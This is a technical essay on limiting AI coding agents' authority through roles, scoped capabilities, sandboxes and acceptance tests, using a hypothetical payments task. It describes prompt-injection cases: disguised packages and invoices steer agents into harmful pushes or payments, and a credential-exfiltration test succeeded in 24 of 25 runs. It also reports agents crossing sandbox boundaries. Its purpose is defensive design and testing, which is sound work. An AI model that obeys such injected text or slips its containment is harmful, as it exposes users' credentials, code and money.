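An attribute-based system uses rules about the properties of the task and the resource. For example, a rule might let a test-fixing task push to a branch if the branch belongs to the repository recorded for that task. A relationship-based system stores links between agents, users and resources, and follows them to work out permissions. OpenFGA is one such system. Its *AI Agent Authorization* documentation describes giving each agent its own identity and recording separately which users it can act for. The company can then remove an agent's link to a user without changing the user's access.

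| Approach | What the administrator writes | What the system records for the payments task |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain roles** | 1,000 roles | which role the task has |
| **Role parameters** | 20 roles with blanks | the repository and branch |
| **Attributes** | about 20 rules | labels for the task's type, repository and branch |
| **Relationships** | about 20 definitions | links from the task to its repository and branch |

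OpenFGA argues that roles can't represent an agent's work unless new roles are created for every resource. This is true of plain roles but not of roles with parameters. All three alternatives move the details from the role definitions into data about each task, and that data controls access. If the payments agent could edit its own repository label, it could give itself access to another repository, so the harness or another trusted program must set the label.

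The alternatives can also make access harder to review. With attribute-based access control, which people and agents can push to payments depends on the rules and on every current label. OpenFGA has queries that list who can access an object and which objects someone can access.

A role for fixing tests in payments that is limited to one branch and expires at 11:00 allows much the same actions as the task's capabilities. But the code server looks up the role from the agent's identity, whereas a capability comes with the request. This difference matters when someone else influences what the agent requests.

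### The confused deputy

The compiler that overwrote a billing file, which Bucci and colleagues use as an example, comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy describes it as a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time:

1. Tymshare installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there, so that it could record usage statistics.
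2. The company kept its billing file, BILL, in the same directory.
3. A user ran the compiler and gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler could write to SYSX and allowed it.
5. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to use for each.

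Hardy explains why the obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew to include 14 "ands" and "ors".

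An agent that works under the developer's role can make the same mistake. Suppose a package's instructions tell whoever runs the tests to save the report as "deploy.yml" in the "release" repository. The package's author can't write to that repository, but the developer can. The agent saves the report there and pushes it. The code server checks the developer's role and accepts the push, which overwrites the company's deployment settings with the report. The push satisfies all of Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules because the developer has an active role that allows it, even though the package's author chose the file.

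A role limited to payments would stop this push. But if that role covers every branch in payments, the package could still direct the agent to the wrong branch.

Hardy's solution is to combine the name and the permission in a capability. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL couldn't make the compiler write to that file by typing its name. Likewise, the package's author can name "release" in the instructions but can't supply a capability for it, and the payments agent has none.

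This works only if the program selects a capability for each request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this requirement "no ambient authority". If the harness holds tokens for several tasks and automatically uses whichever one fits the request, the name in the request again determines the permission. Thakker calls a proxy that adds credentials to any request a "confused deputy waiting for instructions". The harness should therefore keep each task's tokens separate. If one token covers many repositories, Bucci and colleagues advise first making a narrower token for the chosen resource and using that in the request.

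### Misusing a valid capability

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), tested how well capabilities protect against confused deputy attacks by defining the attack formally in a small programming language. They define a program as safe if, for every protected location, either the attacker can't influence its final value or the attacker could have written that value directly.

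Capabilities provably stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the location, but not those in which the deputy, a trusted program, already has the right capability and the attacker influences what it writes. For example, the deputy might copy a value from a place the attacker controls into a protected one. Even if the deputy can write only 41 or 42, the attacker's input might decide which.

The payments agent could face the second kind of attack if the project allows two versions of a library. Text in a package might persuade the agent to choose the version with a known security flaw, and the agent's capabilities would permit every download and push.

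| What the injected text requests | Developer's role | Role for all of payments | Capability for "fix-rounding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A push to "release"** | allowed | refused | refused |
| **A push to another branch of payments** | allowed | allowed | refused |
| **A flawed library version on "fix-rounding"** | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Rajani and colleagues propose tracking where each value came from and refusing to write values with untrusted influences to protected locations. Tracking only direct copies misses untrusted influence on a choice, such as whether to write 41 or 42. Tracking choices as well prevents every such attack in their programming language. This would be hard to apply to a language model, because anything the model reads may influence anything it produces. After the agent read one untrusted package, a strict system would have to treat all its later pushes as suspect.

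Some outside influence is also legitimate. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler story, the compiler also writes a bill that depends on the user's program, so they let a programmer mark the parts that may act on outside input. Pull request review serves a similar purpose in the payments task, where the company accepts that strangers' packages affect the fix, but a person checks the result before merging it.

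### Objections to capabilities

Miller and colleagues respond to three claims that they say have discouraged people from using capabilities. One is that capabilities are just access-control lists in another form, since the two are the rows and columns of the same matrix. They reply that the matrix records permissions at one moment but not how programs name resources or pass permissions on. Rajani and colleagues later proved a formal difference between the two. Their access-control rules let a program hold a reference that it isn't allowed to use, while their capability rules don't.

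Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can take a capability back from its holder, but they point out that it can stop working. Redell described a way to do this in 1974. To give Bob temporary access to Carol, Alice creates a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol. She gives Bob access to the forwarder and keeps the control that turns it off. Once she turns it off, the capability stops working for Bob and anyone he shared it with.

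The confinement objection to capabilities is that a holder can pass one to anyone. Miller and colleagues trace this to Boebert's 1984 example of a system meant to keep secret information out of a less secret area. A program in the less secret area stored its write capability in memory as if it were ordinary data. A program with access to secrets read the capability there and could then use it to leak the secrets. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so reading the memory doesn't give a program the capability. A holder can also pass a capability only if it already has another one that lets it reach the recipient.

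Both replies depend on what kind of capability a system uses. Miller and colleagues accept that the claims about revocation and confinement are true if capabilities work like keys that people can copy and give to anyone. Many agent tokens work this way. If the payments agent can read its push token, it can post the token in a pull request, and anyone who sees it may be able to push until it expires. When the harness keeps the token and gives the model only the name "push-fix", the harness acts like Alice's forwarder. It can stop accepting the name at any time, and the name is useless to anyone else.

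Roles still have an advantage in auditing, which the three claims don't cover. A server that checks only whether a token is valid may not record who used it, and if holders can narrow and share tokens offline, nobody has a full list of who could use them.

Bucci and colleagues answer part of this objection. They describe a file owner, Alice, who gives Carol access because Bob asks her to. The log shows that Alice changed the access list, but not that Bob asked her to. If Bob instead delegates his own access to Carol, the chain of delegations records his part in it. That record helps trace responsibility after Carol has used her access. To find out who can push to payments right now, the company needs a central register of the capabilities it has issued and a way to prevent agents from passing them on unrecorded.

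### Whose identity the agent should use

A role also has to belong to somebody. The payments agent could use the developer's identity, its own, or both:

| Identity | What the code server checks | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's only** | what she may do | the agent can do everything she can, and the logs don't tell them apart |
| **Agent's only** | what the agent service may do | a user can get the agent to do things she may not do herself |
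| **Both** | whether both may do it | the agent can do anything the two have in common, even if the task doesn't need it |

If the server checks only the agent's identity, users can read data through the agent that they can't access themselves. Suppose the agent service can read all 50 repositories and a contractor can read only one. The contractor can ask the agent to summarise the other 49, which makes the agent a confused deputy again, even without an injected instruction. This problem is easy to miss because using only the agent's identity looks like good practice.

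In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker recommends choosing an agent's identity by the kind of work it does. An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting tickets, should run under its own identity. An agent that does a task for a person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. He rules out using the person's login alone.

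By this test, the payments agent needs both identities. The developer may merge into payments but the agent service may not, so the agent can't merge. This requires a separate check that confirms both identities have permission, because adding an agent role to the developer's session would give the session the permissions of both roles, including her permission to merge.

Giving the agent its own identity can weaken separation of duties. Sandhu and colleagues warn that these controls fail if one person has two user identifiers. Suppose the company doesn't let developers approve their own changes. The agent opens the pull request under its own name, and the developer who requested the fix approves it. The server allows the merge because the names differ, although no second person has checked the work. If the pull request records both the agent's and the developer's identities, the server can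 require approval from a second person.

Bucci and colleagues ask whether a short-lived agent, such as one that starts every hour and runs for a few seconds, should have the same identity each time. A new account for every run would be hard to manage, but if all runs shared one account, the company would have trouble telling them apart. It could keep one identity for the agent service and record a separate task number with each action.

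### A role as the ceiling

Roles and capabilities can work together because, under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's third rule, a user can run a transaction only if her role allows it, but the role doesn't guarantee that she can. In their example, a trainee has the "Supervisor" role, with extra restrictions that leave only some of its transactions available.

A role can therefore help set the payments task's ceiling, while capabilities grant only the part the task needs:

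| | Agent's role | Task's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the limits** | administrator | harness, from the task's approved scope |
| **Repositories** | all 50 | payments |
| **Pushes** | any unprotected branch | "fix-rounding" only |
| **Pull requests** | any number | one |
| **Duration** | until the administrator changes the role | until 10:50 for the push and pull request |

The administrator still has one role to review instead of 1,000. The capabilities can also control the order of the work. Sandhu and colleagues say that roles don't directly control sequences of operations, but other controls can be added on top. In the payments task, the harness requests the push capability only after the agent has a fix.

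The code server should check the role as well as the token on every push. Then, if the administrator removes the role's permission to push at 10:35, the server can refuse a token issued at 10:30 instead of accepting it until it expires.

Hardy would object to the combination, because he says that systems that added capabilities to older access controls sometimes suffered more from the disadvantages of both than they gained from the advantages. The worst case for the payments task would be a server that accepted either the role or the token, because the agent could then leave out its token and push to any unprotected branch under its role. The server must therefore use the role only to refuse requests, never to authorise one without a token, and the agent's account must have no other login that works without a task token.

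## How sandboxing compares

Roles and capabilities both depend on a server to refuse a request. But when the payments tests open a file on the developer's computer, the code server isn't involved. Her operating system controls access, and it normally lets the tests open any file her account can open. A sandbox reduces what the operating system allows.

### What each kind of sandbox isolates

The kernel is the part of an operating system that gives programs access to files, memory, devices and the network. Programs request this access through system calls, and sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

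Process restrictions, such as Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, use the computer's own kernel but make it refuse more requests. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes how a process confines itself. The process lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing files, and adds exceptions, such as writing inside one directory. Once the process applies these rules, the kernel refuses every listed action that has no exception. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove any, and every program it starts inherits them. A harness can therefore start a small program that confines itself and then runs the agent's command.

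Landlock's network rules restrict connections by port, not by server. If a rule allows port 443, which HTTPS uses, a program can connect to any server on that port, so limiting destinations requires something else, such as a proxy. Salaün's sample code also skips any restriction that the running kernel doesn't support, so the same agent could have no network limits on a machine with an older kernel.

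*Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers share the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel affects all of them. gVisor, an add-on for containers, reduces this risk by handling system calls in a separate program that acts as a second kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, running on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), or in something the host shares with the machine, to reach the host.

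| Sandbox | What it separates | What the company has to trust | Reported or intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process restrictions** | chosen files, ports and other resources | the host's kernel | one design aims to start in under 10 ms |
| **Container** | files, processes, usually the network | the host's kernel | more set-up than a process restriction |
| **Container with gVisor** | the same | gVisor, then the host's kernel | file reads 20–40% slower |
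| **Virtual machine** | a whole operating system | the hypervisor and anything shared with the host | low hundreds of ms to start a small one, plus memory |

The 10-millisecond target comes from *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a lightweight Linux sandbox. It argues that containers and small virtual machines can add disproportionate overhead to a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. The total overhead depends on how often the sandbox starts. If a virtual machine takes 200 milliseconds to start, using one for the whole payments task adds only that delay, but starting a new one for each of 300 commands adds a minute.

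The gVisor figure comes from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare and also reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. The paper describes both overheads as acceptable because a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. This makes sense for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model. But the payments agent runs a test suite that may read thousands of files, so slower reads could noticeably lengthen its task.

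Compatibility also affects the choice of sandbox. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026) explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that the code editor Cursor uses Seatbelt on macOS because containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 usability tests. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own system, each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The paper warns against generalising from these results, partly because the products have different purposes.

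Strong isolation can also keep a company's security software out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that customers' monitoring tools couldn't inspect the virtual machine used by Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The case for sandboxing

Suppose the harness approves the command that runs the payments tests, and one of the downloaded packages then starts a second program that tries to read the developer's private key. The harness checked only the first command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this gap as its main argument for operating-system controls, because attackers use an approved tool to reach a restricted one. Operating-system controls still apply to the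 second program because the kernel handles its request to open the key file, however many programs ran in between.

A sandbox can do this without any information about the task. It needs only the location of the checkout and a list of permitted servers. The same kind of policy could cover most of the company's 20 types of task in all 50 repositories, and it would also confine a program that nobody had analysed. By contrast, before the harness can issue the push capability, someone has to work out that the fix needs a push to one branch.

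Sandboxing works even when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect because they treat what the user types as what the user intends. Blocking access to either the credentials or the outside address would have stopped the theft. The rate comes from one prompt and doesn't apply to other attacks, but the argument for enforcing limits regardless of intention doesn't depend on it.

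### What NVIDIA's red team requires

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, bases its guidance on experience rather than a published experiment. It considers three controls mandatory:

| Control | What it prevents | Payments example |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow network connections only to known destinations** | stolen data leaving, or an attacker controlling the machine remotely | allow the code server and the package registry |
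| **Block writes outside the workspace** | changes to files that run automatically later | protect the start-up file for the developer's terminal |
| **Block writes to agent configuration, wherever it is** | new hooks or tool settings that run outside the sandbox | protect the agent's settings even inside the checkout |

The rule on configuration files is easy to miss because the agent needs to write to most of the checkout. An agent that could also change its own settings there could affect a program that starts outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore says users should edit these files by hand, and the agent's software shouldn't offer approval for such changes.

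NVIDIA allows access to other files outside the workspace if the user approves, except for a list of sensitive paths that stay blocked even with approval. It wants a new approval for each request. Since people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, this will work only if exceptions are rare. A company can make them rarer by approving in advance the few servers and files that its tasks normally need.

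NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't make it mandatory. Without that block, protecting the developer's files depends largely on the network controls. If a permitted server accepts uploads from strangers, a program can read the files and send them there. The payments company should block both the reads and the uploads. NVIDIA also recommends using a separate kernel, keeping secrets out of the agent's environment, and clearing old code and secrets from long-lived sandboxes.

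### Sandboxes in current coding agents

Coding agents take different approaches to sandboxing. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five agents that run every command in a Docker container, while those without containers used very different safety measures. Defaults also vary. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 systems, describes Claude Code's sandbox as opt-in. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. The code editor Zed also has its sandbox on by default.

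| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On by default** | no | yes | yes |
| **Where commands can write** | working directory | workspace and temporary directories | project directories |
| **Network access** | asks before each new domain | off | off |
| **The repository's ".git" directory** | in a worktree, writable except for hooks and configuration | read-only | no writes |

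Git stores its history in the ".git" directory, so it has to write there to commit a change. With the defaults described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the payments agent could edit the code but couldn't commit the fix inside the sandbox. Claude Code allows commits from a worktree while protecting the hooks that other worktrees share. Zed doesn't let an agent request write access to ".git", because the agent could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

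Turning on a sandbox isn't always enough. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists several defaults that a company may want to change in Claude Code:

- Commands can read almost the whole computer, including saved cloud credentials and SSH keys.
- Commands inherit environment variables, including any passwords in them.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.
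- If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside.

Administrators can block the credential directories, prevent Claude Code from starting without the sandbox, and turn off the retry. Another setting removes Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials from the environment. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Claude Code also applies the file rules in its permission settings to the sandbox, but a file blocked only in the sandbox settings may remain open to the built-in tools.

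Codex's cloud version avoids some of these problems by splitting the work into two phases. During setup, it can use the network and any configured secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. This would suit the payments task if the company knew in advance which packages the tests needed.

Sandboxes can also reduce the number of approval prompts, because the agent asks only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported an 84 percent fall in permission prompts in its internal use of Claude Code. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland say that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures come from companies that sell the agents, and they measure interruptions, not attacks prevented. The Cursor comparison may also reflect differences between users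 or tasks, because only a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox.

Agents sometimes have to learn what the sandbox blocks. Cursor's developers found that agents kept retrying the same blocked command. Agents recovered much better after the developers changed the tool's output to name the restriction that caused the failure and, in some cases, suggest asking for more access.

### What isolation leaves to the credential

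A virtual machine can't protect data stored outside it. Suppose the payments agent runs in one but holds an administrator's credential for the company's cloud account. The agent asks the cloud provider to delete the production database. The virtual machine allows requests to the provider's address, and the provider accepts the credential and deletes the data. The isolation has worked as designed, but rebuilding the virtual machine won't restore the database. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment. The PocketOS deletion was also a single call to a cloud provider, so a sandbox that allowed that provider's address wouldn't have prevented it.

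A narrow credential has the opposite weakness. If the agent has only the push capability for "fix-rounding" but runs without a sandbox, a malicious package can still read the developer's other files, send them away and install a program that starts whenever she logs in, all without using the push token.

| What a malicious package could do | With the developer's key | With only the task's capabilities |
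|---|---|---|
| **Without a sandbox** | damage her computer and all 50 repositories | damage her computer and push harmful code to one branch |
| **With a sandbox** | damage the checkout and all 50 repositories | damage the checkout and push harmful code to one branch |

The "only" in the last column is hard to achieve without a sandbox, because the package can search the computer for other credentials. A credential proxy depends on isolation in the same way. This is a good reason to set up the sandbox before spending much time narrowing tokens.

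A list of permitted servers can also grant more than it appears to. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so its sandbox allowed that address. Someone reported that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account at the same address. The proxy checked only the destination, so it let the upload through. Anthropic now describes an entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because it makes every function at that address available. To make the network limit work, the company had to add a credential check that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

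The same problem could arise if the payments company used a public code-hosting service. Allowing the service's address would let a program push the company's code to a stranger's repository with a token the stranger supplied. Anthropic's sandbox documentation warns about allowing broad domains for this reason. It also notes that the built-in proxy relies on the server name a program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to misstate where it is connecting.

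The sandbox's boundary may also fail. According to a commentary in SC Media by Ziv Karliner, who runs a company that sells security for AI systems, OpenAI's post-mortem reported that its agents crossed the intended boundaries of internal tests in 2026. Karliner argues that the boundary has to include every system that trusts or acts on the agent's output. In the payments task, that includes the developer's code editor and the build servers, because both may run files that the agent has changed.

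### Local and hosted agents

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, distinguishes local agents from shared ones. A local agent runs in one person's workspace, often with that person's credentials, a shell and a changing set of tools. A shared agent is a hosted service that does a specific job with a few tools. Octopus Deploy argues that sandboxing matters for local agents but has little meaning for shared ones, because their tools are ordinary web services that existing security policies can protect.

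Suppose the agent that sorts support tickets has two typed tools, which accept only arguments of a fixed form. One reads a ticket, and the other sets its label to one of ten values. The model can't open a private file or start a program, because neither tool does that. Running the service in a virtual machine would still help if the service had a security flaw, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong label. The useful limits here are the arguments each tool accepts and the credential it uses.

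*Inside the Scaffold* gives a similar example from software development. In a system called Agentless, the model never runs commands of its own choosing. It produces text, and a fixed program reads that text and carries out the next step. The study concludes that Agentless has fundamentally different isolation needs from an agent with a shell.

The distinction depends on what the agent can run as well as where it runs. Anthropic's claude.ai is a hosted service, but it can execute code that the model writes. It uses a gVisor container with a temporary file system for each session, mainly to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers' data separate. A hosted agent with a "run any script" tool needs a sandbox as much as the payments agent does.

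Many hosted systems keep the model and harness outside the sandbox and put only the tools that run code inside it. Octopus Deploy quotes several companies that recommend this design. The separation keeps credentials and approval decisions away from the code, and the agent can still respond if the sandbox crashes. Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's agent loop out of its virtual machine so that the agent could still respond after a crash. The company says the move had little effect on security because the code still ran inside the virtual machine.

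### A sandbox built from capabilities

A sandbox can be built from capabilities. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added two features to FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. The first, capability mode, removes a process's access to everything programs normally find by a global name, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. Neither the process nor any program it starts can leave this mode.

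The process can then use only the resources it already holds or later receives. Capsicum represents these as Unix's numbered file descriptors and attaches a list of rights to each. There are about 60 possible rights, including reading and writing. A process can only narrow the rights on a descriptor, just as an agent can only narrow a capability it passes to a sub-agent.

A capability can also cover a directory. In Watson and colleagues' example, descriptor 4 refers to the directory "/lib". A confined program can use it to open "libc.so.7" there, but can't open "/etc/passwd", either by its full path or by asking for "../etc/passwd" from descriptor 4. For the payments task, the test runner could start with one capability for the checkout and another for a connection to the proxy. It couldn't open the developer's private key, because it would have no capability for the key or its directory.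 Using capabilities also helps prevent a confused deputy, since supplying a file's name no longer gives access to it.

A version of the compression program gzip that used Capsicum took only about 2.4 milliseconds longer to start, whatever the size of the file. But Watson and colleagues had to add 409 lines to gzip, about 16 percent of its code. They also mistakenly left the confined part using the wrong compression level, and noticed only because the program ran unexpectedly fast. Confining the Chromium web browser with Capsicum took about 100 lines, compared with 560 for Seatbelt and more than 22,000 for Chromium's Windows sandbox. Chromium was an easy case because its developers had already divided it into separate processes for sandboxing.

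This makes Capsicum harder to use with a coding agent, which runs whatever compilers and test tools a project needs. Many of these programs open files by path and start other programs by name. Landlock and Seatbelt can restrict such programs without changing their code, as long as the policy allows access to the files they need.

A container or virtual machine can achieve something similar with larger parts. *Tracekit Box* starts a small virtual machine for each job and gives it only the communication channels that the host chooses. A payments agent in such a machine might have one directory and one channel to the proxy. (Linux also uses "capabilities" to mean pieces of the administrator's power, such as permission to change network settings. These aren't references to particular resources, so they aren't scoped capabilities.)

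### Eight actions in the payments task

The agent's role covers all 50 repositories but doesn't let it merge or deploy. Its sandbox lets programs write only to the checkout, blocks access to the developer's other files, and allows connections only to the code server and package registry. The lease covers the checkout, and the agent has the four capabilities the harness requested.

| Action | Role | Sandbox | Workspace lease | Scoped capability |
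|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read another repository on the code server** | no, because the role covers it | no, because the server is permitted | no, because it covers only the checkout | yes, if the agent can't reach another credential |
| **Read the developer's private key** | no, because the role applies on the server | yes, if every program and file tool follows the same limits | no, because it doesn't restrict reading elsewhere | no, because opening a local file doesn't require the token |
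| **Overwrite another task's files** | no, if both tasks use the same local account | yes, if the other checkout is outside the writable area | yes, if software enforces the lease | no, unless local files also require capabilities |
| **Push to another branch of payments** | only if the branch is protected | no, because the server is permitted | only if another task has leased the branch and a gateway checks | yes, if the server or gateway checks the branch |
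| **Merge into payments** | yes, if the agent can't use the developer's login | no, because the server is permitted | no, because it doesn't grant or refuse merges | yes, if no available token allows merging |
| **Deploy** | yes, if a push can't trigger deployment | yes, if the agent can't reach the deployment service and a push can't trigger it | no, because it doesn't cover the service | yes, if no available token allows deployment and a push can't trigger it |
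| **Send data to an unapproved host** | no, because the role doesn't control the network | yes, if all traffic is filtered and programs can't misstate the destination | no, because it doesn't control the network | no, because a program can connect without the token |
| **Push a backdoor to "fix-rounding"** | no, because the role allows the push | no, because the server is permitted | no, if this task holds the branch or nobody does | no, because the capability allows the push |

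## Testing the limits and finding what they leave open

Most of the protections against those eight actions depend on a condition, such as the gateway checking the branch or the sandbox filtering all traffic. The company should test those conditions before the payments agent starts work, and again whenever the harness, the servers or the policy change.

### An acceptance test for the payments task

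A script should run most of the tests from inside the agent's workspace, using the agent's credentials. If a test relies on a model instead, the model might never try a forbidden push, and the test would pass even if the server would have accepted one.

The evidence should come from the records of the systems that carried out or refused each action. Silverlock allows a model's report to supplement these records but not replace them, because injected text can influence the report as well as the actions.

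| Test | What the script does | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted actions succeed** | reads payments, downloads a listed package, pushes to "fix-rounding", opens one pull request | the new commit and pull request on the code server, the registry's download log |
| **Forbidden actions fail** | tries to read another repository, push to "main", merge, deploy and reach the production database | refusals in server and network logs, and unchanged branches and data |
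| **A late write fails** | pauses a holder with fencing token 33, gives the lease to another task with token 34, then resumes the first | the gateway's refusal of token 33, and the branch still at the second task's commit |
| **A revoked credential stops working** | revokes a token at a recorded time and keeps sending requests | the server's times for the last accepted and first refused request |
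| **A child can't exceed its parent** | has a sub-agent try to push, use an expired token, and compete with another sub-agent for one purchase | the issuer's records, the server's refusals, and one receipt from the seller |
| **The next tenant finds no secrets** | plants fake passwords in files, logs, caches and a running process, then ends the lease | a search of the new workspace, its process list, and any attempt to use a fake password |

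A forbidden action can also fail for a reason unrelated to the limit being tested, such as a mistyped server address. The script should repeat each attempt in a disposable copy of the system with the relevant limit turned off. If the push to "main" still fails there, the first refusal didn't show that the limit works. The tests should also include a forged task identity, which defeated the first version of LeaseGuard.

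Silverlock recommends logging whether each action read, created, updated or deleted data, how much it affected, and which task and person it was for. Encrypted traffic and actions that bypass the enforcement points can leave gaps in the log, so an empty log doesn't prove that nothing happened. The script should also check the branches and data.

### Four measures

The acceptance test gives a pass or a fail. Four measures show how far the limits are from what the company wants. The numbers here are illustrative:

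| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Unused share of granted permissions** | unused permissions ÷ granted permissions | 197 ÷ 201 = 98% |
| **Wrongly denied actions** | permitted requests refused ÷ permitted requests made | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |
| **Revocation delay** | time of last accepted request − time of revocation | 10:43:35 − 10:43:00 = 35 seconds |
| **Forbidden effects still reachable** | forbidden effects with an open route ÷ forbidden effects tested | 2 ÷ 25 = 8% |

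The first example assumes that the agent uses the developer's key, which lets it read, push, open pull requests and merge in all 50 repositories. Including permission to download packages, the agent has 201 permissions. It fixes the test using four of them and does nothing wrong, but an injected instruction could have led it to use any of the other 197. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour. If the agent had only the four capabilities the task needs, the unused share for the same run would be zero.

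A 3 percent rate of wrongful refusals can interrupt many tasks. If a task requires 20 permitted requests and each has an independent 3 percent chance of refusal, only $0.97^{20}$, or 54 percent, of tasks finish without a refusal.

The script needs a token without a use limit for the revocation test, because a limited token could run out of uses before the revocation takes effect. If the script sends a request every five seconds, the true delay in the example is between 35 and 40 seconds. A server that never receives notice of the revocation would accept the token until 10:50, a delay of seven minutes. The company should report the longest delay across all its servers and sub-agents, because an attacker needs only one that still accepts the token.

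A forbidden effect counts as reachable if any route to it works. In the example, the script pushed to "main" over SSH, and its push to "fix-rounding" started a build job with deployment secrets. The list of open routes is more useful than the percentage, since a single open route could lead to the production database. The measure also covers only the effects that somebody listed.

### What 60 clean tests support

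Suppose the company next runs the agent itself against 60 different injected instructions, and none causes a forbidden effect. If each test has a probability $p$ of failure and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

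This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 60 clean tests it gives a bound of 5 percent, close to the exact figure of 4.9 percent, so the results are still compatible with a failure in about one run in 20. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 clean tests, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

Sixty runs of the same injected text wouldn't support this conclusion for other texts. The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same mix as the tests, and a real attacker can keep rewriting an instruction until it works. Repeating a test adds less when a fixed rule makes the decision, because a server that refuses a push to "main" once will normally refuse it again. Revocations and late writes still need repeated tests, since their results depend on timing.

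### What the benchmarks measure

A company could take attacks from a public benchmark, and AgentDojo is the most common one in this field. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, used version 1.2.1, which pairs user tasks with injected tasks in 949 combinations across office work, banking, travel and Slack. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that an attack's success in AgentDojo is judged from the tool calls and the final state of the simulated services, not from the agent's account.

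AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed text, so a defence can do well by recognising that text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having another model rewrite each injection over six rounds. The only feedback that model received was how often each version worked. The paper tested ten defences on three of AgentDojo's four suites, leaving out the office-work suite because agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

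A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack when GPT-4o-mini was the agent, but it let 28.0 percent of the rewritten attacks succeed. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The filter removed the original injection, a message addressed to the AI assistant. The rewritten injection looked like part of an ordinary invoice and gave the attacker's account number, so the filter let it through and the agent paid.

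Progent, which restricts tool calls, did better: 8.2 percent of the fixed attacks and 7.7 percent of the rewritten ones succeeded. But on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents using Progent completed less than 7 percent of tasks even without an attack. A company needs both figures, because a low attack success rate means little if the agent can hardly do anything.

Ma and colleagues ran each setting once and used mostly smaller models, so small differences may be noise. Their attacker had no information about the defence, and a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

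AgentDojo also tests one agent at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended it to agents that call other agents, as MultiAgentDojo. Important parts of access control remain untested:

| Subject | What current benchmarks cover | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| **Alternative plans** | whether the agent completes the task | whether another good plan needed less access |
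| **Changing grants** | tasks with fixed permissions | expiry, revocation or a new approval during the task |
| **Delegation** | injections that pass between agents in MultiAgentDojo | shared budgets and limits on a child's authority |
| **Adaptive attacks** | rewritten injections in AutoDojo | attackers with more time or knowledge of the defence |

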